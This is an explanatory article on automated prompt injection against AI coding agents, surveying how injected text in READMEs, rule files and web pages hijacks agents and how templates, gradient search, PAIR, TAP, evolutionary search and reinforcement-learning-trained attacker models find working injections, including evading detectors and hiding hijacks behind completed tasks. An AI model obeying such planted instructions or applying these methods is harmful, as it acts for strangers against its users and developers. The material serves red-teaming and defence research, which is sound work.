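# Automated prompt injection attacks on AI systems that write code

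## What is prompt injection, and why are code-writing systems exposed to it?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The attacker places instructions in the model's input, and the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use other tools to write programs. With this access, it can do more damage than a chatbot, which may print something silly. Coding agents are exposed to injection because much of what they read comes from strangers, such as open-source code, documentation, bug reports and web pages. People wrote the first injections by hand, but programs and specially trained models now write them as well.

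The name "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, just after Riley Goodside published experiments with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Goodside told the model to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore that order and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. A day later, the software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and explained why the trick was a security problem. Companies were already building products that combined a fixed instruction with whatever text a customer supplied and sent the result to a model.

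### One sequence, no wall

Before a model processes a prompt, software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model then predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is built in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a list of items and assigns each one a role. The roles, in decreasing order of authority, are system, developer, user and assistant. A server then turns the list into a single prompt. The company's rules, the user's request, a web page and the model's earlier reasoning therefore all end up in one stream, separated by markers called role tags.

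The tags express a ranking that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) says that developers teach the model to put higher-ranking instructions first when two conflict. The weak point is that the model learns only a tendency to give some text more weight than other text, whereas an operating system mechanically blocks an ordinary program from writing to protected memory.

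Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliable that tendency is by examining the internal activity of several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from that activity, which tag surrounded a token. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then removed the tags from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags. The style of the text outweighed its new tags. The classifier gave the parts written in the style of the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, against 2% for user text.

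That case study covers one conversation and one small model, but the same measure predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Even so, injected commands often fail. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it in 0–2% of trials. Training teaches models to ignore a lot of injected text, but it doesn't guarantee that they will ignore all of it.

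### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile text, hoping to override the developer's instructions. Willison recorded an early case in which a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and within days strangers got it to threaten the president.

In indirect prompt injection, the hostile text sits in content that the model reads as it works, such as a file, a web page or an issue report. The user is usually the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this version of the attack and showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could take control of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside it. In one demonstration, the chatbot steered the conversation towards getting the user's real name. The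 planted text contained only the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. An attacker therefore only needs to leave text where the model is likely to read it, without access to the victim's computer or a detailed script. The paper compares processing such text to running a stranger's code.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules, for example to get help with a weapon. According to *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a web page that preserves Willison's wording, an attack counts as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as injection when the user's message impersonates a higher-ranking role.

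A jailbreaker usually asks for something that a well-trained model should refuse no matter who asks. An attacker using prompt injection can ask a coding agent to do something ordinary, like upload a file or run a command, and the request is wrong only because of where it came from.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database delete a table. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command with a placeholder and pass the visitor's entry separately. The database then treats the entry as a value, whatever it contains.

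Willison at first hoped for the same separation in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, makes the fullest case against the analogy. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, worries that security staff who know SQL injection will assume they can fix prompt injection too. A database engine handles commands and values separately, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model processes its whole prompt the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers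 can train a model to favour instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data, but the underlying technology still does not separate the two.

David C therefore prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that some risk will always remain and to limit what a hijacked model could do.

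Present models have no such boundary inside the prompt. David C writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever build one. Whether or not that forecast is right, anyone deploying a coding agent today is relying on a model that lacks one.

### The parts of a coding agent

A code-writing system consists mainly of a model and a harness. The model reads the prompt and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, carries out its tool calls and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

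Coding agents work in a loop, which Bolin describes for Codex. The harness sends the prompt, and the model responds with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can include hundreds of these requests. As the prompt grows, so does the share of it that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

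The model acts through tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and connecting to outside services, and adds that the agent can run any command the user could run from a terminal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write in *Your AI, My Shell* that agents built into code editors may have all of the editor's privileges. A developer's account often has access to passwords, access keys and unpublished code, so an agent running under that account may have access to them too.

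Permissions are the harness's rules for which tool requests to run immediately, which to ask the user to approve and which to refuse. A harness may also confine commands to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. The sandbox may not cover every tool. In the version of Codex that Bolin describes, it covers the agent's own command tool but not third-party tools that the user has added, which must provide their own guardrails.

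Outside text mostly enters as tool output, which has the lowest rank in the hierarchy. Rule files, such as AGENTS.md, are an exception. They contain standing instructions that a coding agent loads when it starts work. Claude Code loads its own version, CLAUDE.md, as a user message, so text from a file in the project folder has the same rank as the user's own words.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can tamper with such files. Wallace and colleagues treat AGENTS.md as privileged and assume that the attacker cannot change it. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker can poison a rule file before the developer downloads it, since developers copy these files from public collections and seldom check them line by line. Each assumption seems reasonable for some projects, but results under one may not hold under the other.

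### What changed after code completion

Earlier coding tools exposed developers to prompt injection much less. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of these tools into code completion (2020–2022), chat assistants (2022–2024) and agents (from 2024). A completion tool suggests the next few lines while the programmer types. Greshake and colleagues tested an attack on one such tool, GitHub Copilot, by planting instructions in a comment inside a software package. They found that injection was possible but very sensitive to context, and that its effect shrank considerably in larger applications. Even a successful injection only produced a suggestion on the screen, and a person still had to read it, accept it and run the program.

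An agent runs the program itself. The user can still approve each command, but users tend to do so less over time. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Most commands are routine, so most of those approvals were probably right, and the 97% figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval for each action with an automated check as the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Developers now often review finished work, after dozens of commands have run.

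### Writing the attack down

A little notation makes later results easier to compare. It follows Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, with slightly shorter symbols. Let $u$ be the user's task, $x$ the outside context that the model reads along the way, and $g$ the attacker's goal. The attacker writes an injected text $p$ and inserts it into $x$, which gives $x \oplus p$. The target model $M$, the model that the attacker means to hijack, then produces a response, and the attempt scores

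$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(u,\, x \oplus p) \text{ fulfils } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score does not depend on whether the model also completes $u$. The attack counts as a success even if the agent does what its user asked in addition to the attacker's task. An agent's response includes its actions, so Liu and colleagues define the attack by whether the editor executes the unauthorised command.

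Suppose now that a test has $N$ cases, each with its own task and goal, and that the attacker makes $k$ attempts at each. Write $r_{ij}$ for the score of attempt $j$ on case $i$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attempts that succeed, and ASR@k is the share of cases in which at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{ij}, \qquad \text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, r_{ij}.$$

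Yin and colleagues write ASR@1 for the first quantity and use ten attempts for the second.

ASR and ASR@k can differ widely. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the ASR would be about 5% and ASR@10 about 40%, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. If instead the attack always succeeded on one case in twenty and never on the others, both figures would be 5%. So we can't tell from the ASR alone what a persistent attacker could achieve. The name can also be misleading, since Wallace and colleagues plot what they call ASR but define it as the share of cases with at least one success, which is ASR@k in the notation above.

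### A sentence on its way to an action

In a harmless example, a developer downloads an open-source project and asks a coding agent to add installation steps to its README, the text file that introduces the project. The request is $u$, and the existing README is $x$. Near the bottom of the README, a stranger has inserted a sentence, $p$, asking AI assistants to create an empty file named after a fruit. The appearance of that file is $g$.

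1. The harness sends the developer's request to the model, which asks to read the README.
2. The harness runs that command and appends the whole file to the prompt as tool output, stranger's sentence included.
3. The model predicts its next tokens from everything in the prompt. If its training holds, it treats the sentence as part of a document and gets on with the installation steps. If the sentence sounds enough like a request from the user, the model asks for a second tool call, to create the file.
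4. The harness checks its permissions. The developer has allowed the agent to edit files in this folder without asking, so the harness creates the file, and $r = 1$.
5. The model writes the installation steps and reports that the work is done.

The developer may or may not notice a stray file named after a fruit. The harness received two requests in the same format from the same model, and neither included a record of who wrote the sentence that led to it.

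## How can a program search for injections that work?

An attacker who wants to plant injections in thousands of projects can automate the work with a script that uses no AI of its own. The script has a list of goals and a list of templates, which are fixed wordings with a gap for the goal. It combines each template with each goal, inserts the results into many documents, runs an agent on every document and records whether the agent followed the injected instructions.

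AgentDojo, an open test set for AI agents, has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack. It pairs each task with several attacker goals, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the goal in each pair. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ran six injection templates on all 949 pairs, or nearly 5,700 runs per target model. The best template succeeded in 23.6% of cases against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

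Fixed wording is easy to filter because defenders can collect it too and look for recurring phrases. Developers can also train a model to ignore those phrases. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) notes that ten popular jailbreak templates often used the same named personas, which a careful filter could catch. Five of the six templates in *Learning to Inject* never worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection.

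A filter that catches known wording may miss new wording, so attackers have a reason to search for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, scores them and uses the most promising ones to update its next proposals. How well this works depends partly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate how a change in the input affects the output. Some services reveal the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, but often the attacker sees only the finished output.

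### Adjusting tokens with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) needs the weights. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed it for jailbreaking. It adds a short string of tokens, the suffix, to a harmful request and adjusts the suffix until the model is likely to open its reply by agreeing. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y$ the agreeable opening, the method tries to minimise the loss

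$$L(s) = -\log P(y \mid q, s).$$

A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin with $y$. The attacker hopes that a model which has started to agree will go on to give the harmful answer.

Testing every possible change would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG narrows these down with the gradient, a calculation from the model's weights that estimates how much each swap would change the loss. It then repeats three steps:

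1. Use the gradient to list the most promising replacements at each position.
2. Pick a random batch of those swaps and run the model to measure the actual loss for each.
3. Make the best swap.

Nasr and colleagues put the usual cost at 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries for one suffix.

An attacker who lacks the target's weights has to run GCG on an open model and hope the resulting strings transfer to the target. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, but only 2.1% against Claude. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) later tried 50 GCG prompts that had worked on the open model Vicuna, and none worked on GPT-4. They suggested that developers had updated their models to resist GCG, or that meaningless strings transfer badly.

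Most GCG suffixes are also easy to spot because they look like gibberish. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. In Chao and colleagues' tests, such a filter cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 56% to 3%.

GCG has another problem when used for injection. A jailbreaker wants the model to comply, and the probability of an agreeable opening is a reasonable proxy for that. An injection has to produce a particular tool call with the correct details, such as a file name or address, and a model can become more agreeable without becoming more likely to make that call. *Learning to Inject* cites an earlier thesis in which GCG succeeded in 23.0% of AgentDojo cases on the small open model Qwen3-4B, compared with 11.2% for a plain instruction.

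### Conversation and tree search

Two methods from late 2023 use an attacker model instead of the gradient. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), by Chao and colleagues, the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model classifies whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, reply and verdict are added to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model assesses what to improve and writes another prompt. PAIR runs up to 30 of these conversations with at most three attempts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

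PAIR's attacker model writes readable sentences, which are much harder to filter than GCG's strings. The perplexity filter that nearly stopped GCG on Vicuna only reduced PAIR's success rate from 88% to 81%. But PAIR did badly against models with extensive safety training, with success rates of 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, and in conversations of more than 50 attempts the attacker model tended to get stuck in a loop.

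Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, explores several rewrites at once. The attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards any that have drifted from the original request, which saves queries to the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round.

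| Version tested on GPT-4 Turbo | Success | Average queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| TAP without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in success, and discarding off-topic prompts saves most of the queries. The query counts exclude calls to the attacker and evaluator models, so the total number of model calls is higher. TAP also had difficulty with the models that were difficult for PAIR. Its success rate was 4% on Llama 2 and 60% on Claude 3 Opus, where it needed an average of 116 queries.

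These are all jailbreak results on models that are now old. In the thesis results on Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 36.6% of injection cases, better than GCG but well below TAP's jailbreak scores. Another drawback of PAIR and TAP, according to Yin and colleagues, is that they have to repeat the search for every new case. When an attacker model is trained by reinforcement learning, most of that work happens during training.

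### Keeping and varying the best candidates

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate texts. In each round it alters copies of these texts, scores the results and keeps the best as parents for the next round. Some versions also combine parts of two parents. The alterations can be random, but a language model usually makes better ones. In the version by Nasr and colleagues, a critic model gives each attempt a score and written comments, and another model reads a selection of past attempts before writing new candidates.

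The harmless goal in the README example was to make an agent create an empty file named after a fruit. Suppose a search for that goal has two parents, A and B, and an attacker model writes two variants of each. The search tests every variant on five sample projects. It scores each test 0 if the agent ignores the text, 1 if the agent considers creating the file but doesn't, and 2 if the file appears. The scores here are invented.

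| Variant | Scores on five projects | Total | Files created |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |

Nothing has worked yet, but the scores show that B2 and A2 came closest. The search discards the other two and requests variants of these. In the next round, one variant of B2 scores 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so two files have appeared after 40 agent runs. If the search had counted only files, all four variants in the table would have tied at zero, and picking two at random would have kept A2 and B2 only one time in six.

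A careful tester would now try the winning variant on new projects, because the search chose it for doing best on only five runs and some of its score may be luck.

The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95% of the time against two defences that rely on prompting, one that marks off the untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it. Static attacks from AgentDojo succeeded about 1% of the time against the same defences. On a subset of scenarios, however, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human entrants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

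*Learning to Inject* reports weaker results for evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues had not released their code, so it tested a reimplementation, with a budget of 260 queries per case. The search reached a 40% success rate on Qwen3-4B, close to the 42.5% of an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5 nano as the target, it reached 13.9%, against the trained attacker's 36.6%. Both papers may be right, because Nasr and colleagues had assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and a short search can fail on a target that a longer one would beat.

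The methods compare as follows. The costs come from different targets and tasks, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | Access needed | Feedback | Cost of one search | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template script | A way to see the outcome | Pass or fail | One agent run per combination | |
| GCG | Model weights | Probability of a chosen reply | 256,000 queries; 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU | Chao and colleagues |
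| PAIR | Target's replies | Reply and judge's verdict | Up to 90 queries; on Vicuna, about 34 seconds and $0.03 | Chao and colleagues |
| TAP | Target's replies | Reply and score from 1 to 10 | On average, 12 to 29 queries for seven of nine models, 66 and 116 for the others | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| Evolutionary search | Target's replies or actions | Scores, often with comments | Up to 260 queries in one comparison | *Learning to Inject* |

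### Learning from attempts that fail

Pass-or-fail results do little to guide the search when nearly every candidate injection fails. If each candidate has a one in 1,000 chance of working, a round of 15 will produce no successes about 98.5% of the time. The agent's full sequence of actions, or trajectory, is more informative because it shows which files the agent opened, which tools it called, and whether it started on the attacker's task and then stopped.

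*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts each attempt into one of four outcomes: the agent completed the attacker's task, completed part of it, detected the injection and refused, or ignored the text. The program adds a description, such as which steps the agent finished, and an attacker model reads the full history before rewriting the injection. Detected injections score higher than ignored ones, presumably because the agent at least reacted to the text.

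IterInject succeeded in 47.8% of AgentDojo cases against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 39.2% for AgentVigil, an earlier tree search that makes generic rewrites, and 32.9% for the static prompts. Against GLM-5.1, AgentVigil did slightly better. IterInject also starts with disguises drawn from a large public red-teaming effort, so its lead doesn't come from feedback alone. A separate test measured the effects of feedback and starting texts. For goals that cause direct harm, rewriting with feedback raised success from 0% to 18%, good starting texts without rewriting raised it to 24%, and the two together raised it to 67%. Feedback therefore seems to help much more when the search starts from something plausible.

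*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of trajectory feedback, or information about what the agent does as it runs, on an evolutionary search for attacks against coding agents. The attacks' success rate fell from 83.9% to 57.0% when the search scored only the final code. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a wider move from evolving the injected text alone to using this kind of feedback.

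Scoring a trajectory takes care because an agent may have legitimate reasons to upload a file or run a command. *CoDeL* (2026), a project that uses automated attacks to harden agents, gives its judge a run of the same task without the injection for comparison. Actions that also appear in that run don't count as successes for the attacker, and neither do actions the agent took before it encountered the injection. An agent that complains about the injection but then obeys it still counts as hijacked.

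An attacker who plants text in a public project usually can't watch a stranger's agent read it. But they can run a coding agent on their own machine, search for injections that work against it, and publish the best one, relying on it to transfer to other people's agents. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of search in the Claude Code harness, with MiniMax-M2.1 in place of Claude, and it succeeded on five of nine goals. The result covers only that combination of model and harness, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against Claude.

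Searching for better injections gains little against some defences. In the AgentDojo tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, IterInject, AgentVigil and the static prompts each had a success rate of 0.4% against a tool filter, which keeps untrusted content from influencing tool calls.

### The same search, run by defenders

Developers can run all of these searches against their own agents, usually with better access than an attacker has. They can read the complete record of tool calls, and they may have the model's weights. *CoDeL* uses tree search to generate injections in a sandbox, both to test a defending agent and to strengthen it.

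A failed search doesn't prove that an agent is safe, since a better search might succeed. Apparent successes can also be misleading, because a search sometimes finds text that scores well but doesn't affect the agent. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Yin and colleagues were still testing on AgentDojo in September 2026, alongside a newer set, AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks and 560 injection cases. AgentDyn is more relevant to coding agents because one of its three parts covers GitHub, where many developers store and share code. AgentDojo is dated in one respect, since it was designed for agents that act at once. *Learning to Inject* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification first, which broke the test.

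RedCodeAgent (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), whose code is public, targets coding agents specifically. It is itself an agent that chooses among attack tools, including GCG, and keeps a memory of what worked before. One tool rewrites code to achieve the same effect by other means, which can get past a list of forbidden commands. For tests that involve running risky code, scripts check what happened in a sandbox instead of relying on a model to judge the code. RedCodeAgent mainly tests jailbreaks, so a team worried about instructions a stranger has put in a README would learn more from AgentDyn's GitHub cases.

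## How are models trained to write injections?

PAIR and TAP start over for every case because they don't change the attacker model's weights. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model over many rounds. In each round, the attacker model writes an injection, the target model responds, and a program checks whether the attack worked. A training algorithm then adjusts the attacker model's weights to make successful injections more likely. After enough rounds, the attacker model can often write a working injection for a case it wasn't trained on.

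An early paper from OpenAI, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applied automated red-teaming to indirect injection. Earlier automated red-teaming could use a single grader, for example one that recognised unsafe answers. Injections can have almost any goal, so no single grader covers them all. The paper proposed generating the rewards automatically instead.

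### What the training maximises

Write $\pi_\phi$ for the attacker model, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. For a case with user task $u$, outside context $x$ and attacker's goal $g$, the attacker model produces an injected text $p$. The reward is the score $r$ defined earlier. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,x,g)}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid u,x,g)}\,[\,r\,].$$

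The inner average is over the texts that the attacker model might write for one case, and the outer average is over the training cases, so $J$ is the attacker model's expected ASR on those cases. A search instead keeps $\phi$ fixed and looks for one text $p$ that works in one case.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters in *PISmith*. They trained an attacker model on 100 question-answering examples, then tested it on 13 sets of tasks, 12 of which were not used in training. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model trained to resist injection, the attacker's average ASR was 87%. PAIR reached 16% and TAP 11%, although both used more queries to the target in total. These two searches had modest budgets for each case and might have done better with larger ones. The tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, were also easier to hijack than an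 agent's work with tools.

### Why a run of failures teaches nothing

The training methods in these papers build on the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. The attacker model writes a group of $K$ injections for the same case, and GRPO compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to write the injections that scored above the average and less likely to write those that scored below it.

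Suppose the goal is again to make an agent create an empty file named after a fruit, and the attacker model writes eight injections for the README. If only one injection works, the average reward is 1/8. The successful injection's reward is 7/8 above the average and each of the others is 1/8 below it, so GRPO pushes the attacker model strongly towards the injection that worked. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so GRPO doesn't push the model towards any of them.

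In their study of attacks on recent models, Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the probability of an informative group is

$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every attempt fails and the chance that every attempt succeeds. With $K = 8$, the chance of getting a useful group is about 83% when $s = 0.2$, but only about 0.8% when $s = 0.001$. The attacker model therefore needs roughly 100 times as many queries in the second case to get the same number of useful groups. It gets no useful groups if $s = 0$.

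This is a problem for anyone testing a well-defended model, because $s$ is lowest against the models for which a good attacker model would be most useful. Researchers proposed four remedies between October 2025 and September 2026.

### An easy target beside the hard one

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that attack models trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded about 60% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, an open model without special protection. Against commercial models and models with built-in defences, their success rate stayed near zero even after long training.

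Training the attacker model against the easy model first didn't solve the problem, because the attacker ended up specialising in tricks that failed on other models. But Wen and colleagues noticed that some of the injections it wrote midway through this training also worked on the harder model. They therefore trained it against both models at once and gave partial credit for hijacking either. The attacker earns rewards from the easy model from the start, and it earns more for an injection that hijacks both models than for one that hijacks only the easy one.

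Wen and colleagues called the result RL-Hammer and tested it mainly on InjecAgent, a set of cases in which the agent has just two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. It succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-4o, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. They write that RL-Hammer reached at least 80% on every target, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are below that.

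On AgentDojo, where agents have many more tools, the success rate was 51% against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that drop comes from the agents' limited ability. Even when Wen and colleagues gave them the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, GPT-4o completed it only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%.

RL-Hammer was limited as a testing tool because each training run tended to settle on one pattern, which would show a developer only one weakness. In one run, the attacker model learned to put the same sort of polite wording before and after any goal. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the model and keep the wording as a template.

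When RL-Hammer's attacker model was also rewarded for variety, it earned the reward easily by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant questions in front of the same basic request. A reward for evading detection worked much better. A language model acting as a detector caught 85% of RL-Hammer's injections at first and none after the attacker model had trained against it, while the injections' success rate fell only from 100% to 97%.

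The method also needs many queries. Wen and colleagues note that a company might detect and ban an outsider who sends its model so many hostile requests.

### Telling one failure from another

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues introduced AutoInject, a method that tries to learn from failed injections. A second language model compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one would work better. Two failed injections can then receive different rewards, so GRPO can compare injections even in a group where all of them failed.

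In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, this extra signal mattered most when successes were rare.

| Version of AutoInject | ASR on GPT-4.1 nano | ASR on GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without changing the attacker model's weights | 88.3% | 19.4% |

The second model's comparison only estimates which text is more likely to work on the target, and that estimate may be wrong. AutoInject also trains separately on each pair of user task and attacker's goal, so it falls somewhere between a search and a reusable attacker model.

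AutoInject can also reward an injection when the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. A user whose task went well has less reason to look for signs of a hijacking. Across AgentDojo, agents running on GPT-5 nano completed 90% of their users' tasks under attack, compared with 80% without an attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker often couldn't see whether a stranger's task had succeeded. This part of the reward is more realistic for developers testing their own agents, or for attackers practising on a copy.

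### Exploring longer and learning more from each success

*PISmith* identifies two ways rare rewards undermine GRPO. First, the attacker model may succeed a few times by luck and start imitating the details of the injections that worked. Its outputs then become more and more alike, and it stops exploring before it finds anything that works widely. Second, even if it keeps exploring, the many failures can outweigh the few successes when GRPO updates the model.

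To address the first problem, Yin and colleagues gave the attacker model a bonus for unpredictable word choices. The bonus is largest when successes are rare and shrinks as they become common. It also switches off when the text is already varied enough, because otherwise the model starts to write gibberish. For the second problem, they gave successful attempts extra weight when successes were rare. They then tested each fix alone against Meta-SecAlign-8B.

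| Training method | Average ASR on 13 sets of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Exploration bonus only | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |

Giving successes extra weight helps little by itself, presumably because an attacker model that has stopped exploring rarely succeeds. RL-Hammer, trained on the same data, reached 48%.

Agents were harder to hijack. After training on AgentDojo's office tasks, PISmith had an attack success rate of 24% against GPT-5 nano on the full test set. The rate rose to 52% when Yin and colleagues added the GitHub cases from AgentDyn to the training data. The first result understated GPT-5 nano's vulnerability because the attacker model had been trained on too narrow a set of tasks.

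### A ladder of harder targets

PISmith makes better use of rare successes, but it still needs some to learn from. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues tried to train attacker models directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, two versions of a model that OpenAI had trained against automated attacks. Neither PISmith nor RL-Hammer produced any successful injections in the final tests. The study did not include AutoInject, whose comparisons might have provided a training signal even without successes.

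Their remedy was a curriculum of targets, each harder to hijack than the last. The attacker model started as a small open model and trained against each target in turn, keeping the weights it had already learned. The algorithm, taken from PISmith, and the training cases stayed the same throughout. The training cases were the 180 GitHub cases among AgentDyn's 560. Yin and colleagues tested each finished attacker model on all 560 cases, with ten injections for each.

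| Targets during training, in order | Final target | ASR | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of first target made a large difference, even with the same number of stages. Yin and colleagues illustrate why with one GitHub case. The attacker model trained first against GPT-4o mini learned to order the agent to abandon the user's task. This works on a weak model, but developers train stronger ones to reject instructions that conflict with the user's task. Training against GPT-5 nano first instead rewarded injections that kept the user's task and presented the attacker's goal as part of it, and the later stages refined this approach. One case can't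 establish a general rule, but it suggests that an easy target is useful only if the tricks that work on it have some chance of working on the next one.

Removing Luna from the middle of the longest sequence cut ASR@10 against Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. To find out why, Yin and colleagues tested the attacker models just before they began training on Terra, giving each model ten attempts at each of the 180 GitHub cases. The model that had trained only on GPT-5 nano failed in all 1,800 attempts. The one that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, across 11 cases, which was enough to get the training started.

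With zero successes in 1,800 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly have been as high as about 0.17%, if the attempts were independent. Even at that rate, only about 1.3% of groups of eight attempts would be informative, so training would be extremely slow.

The overall scores are somewhat inflated because they include the GitHub cases used for training. Against Terra, ASR@10 was 58.3% on those cases, 45.0% on the daily-life cases and 31.7% on the shopping cases. The last two scores are a better guide to performance on new tasks, and both are still far above zero.

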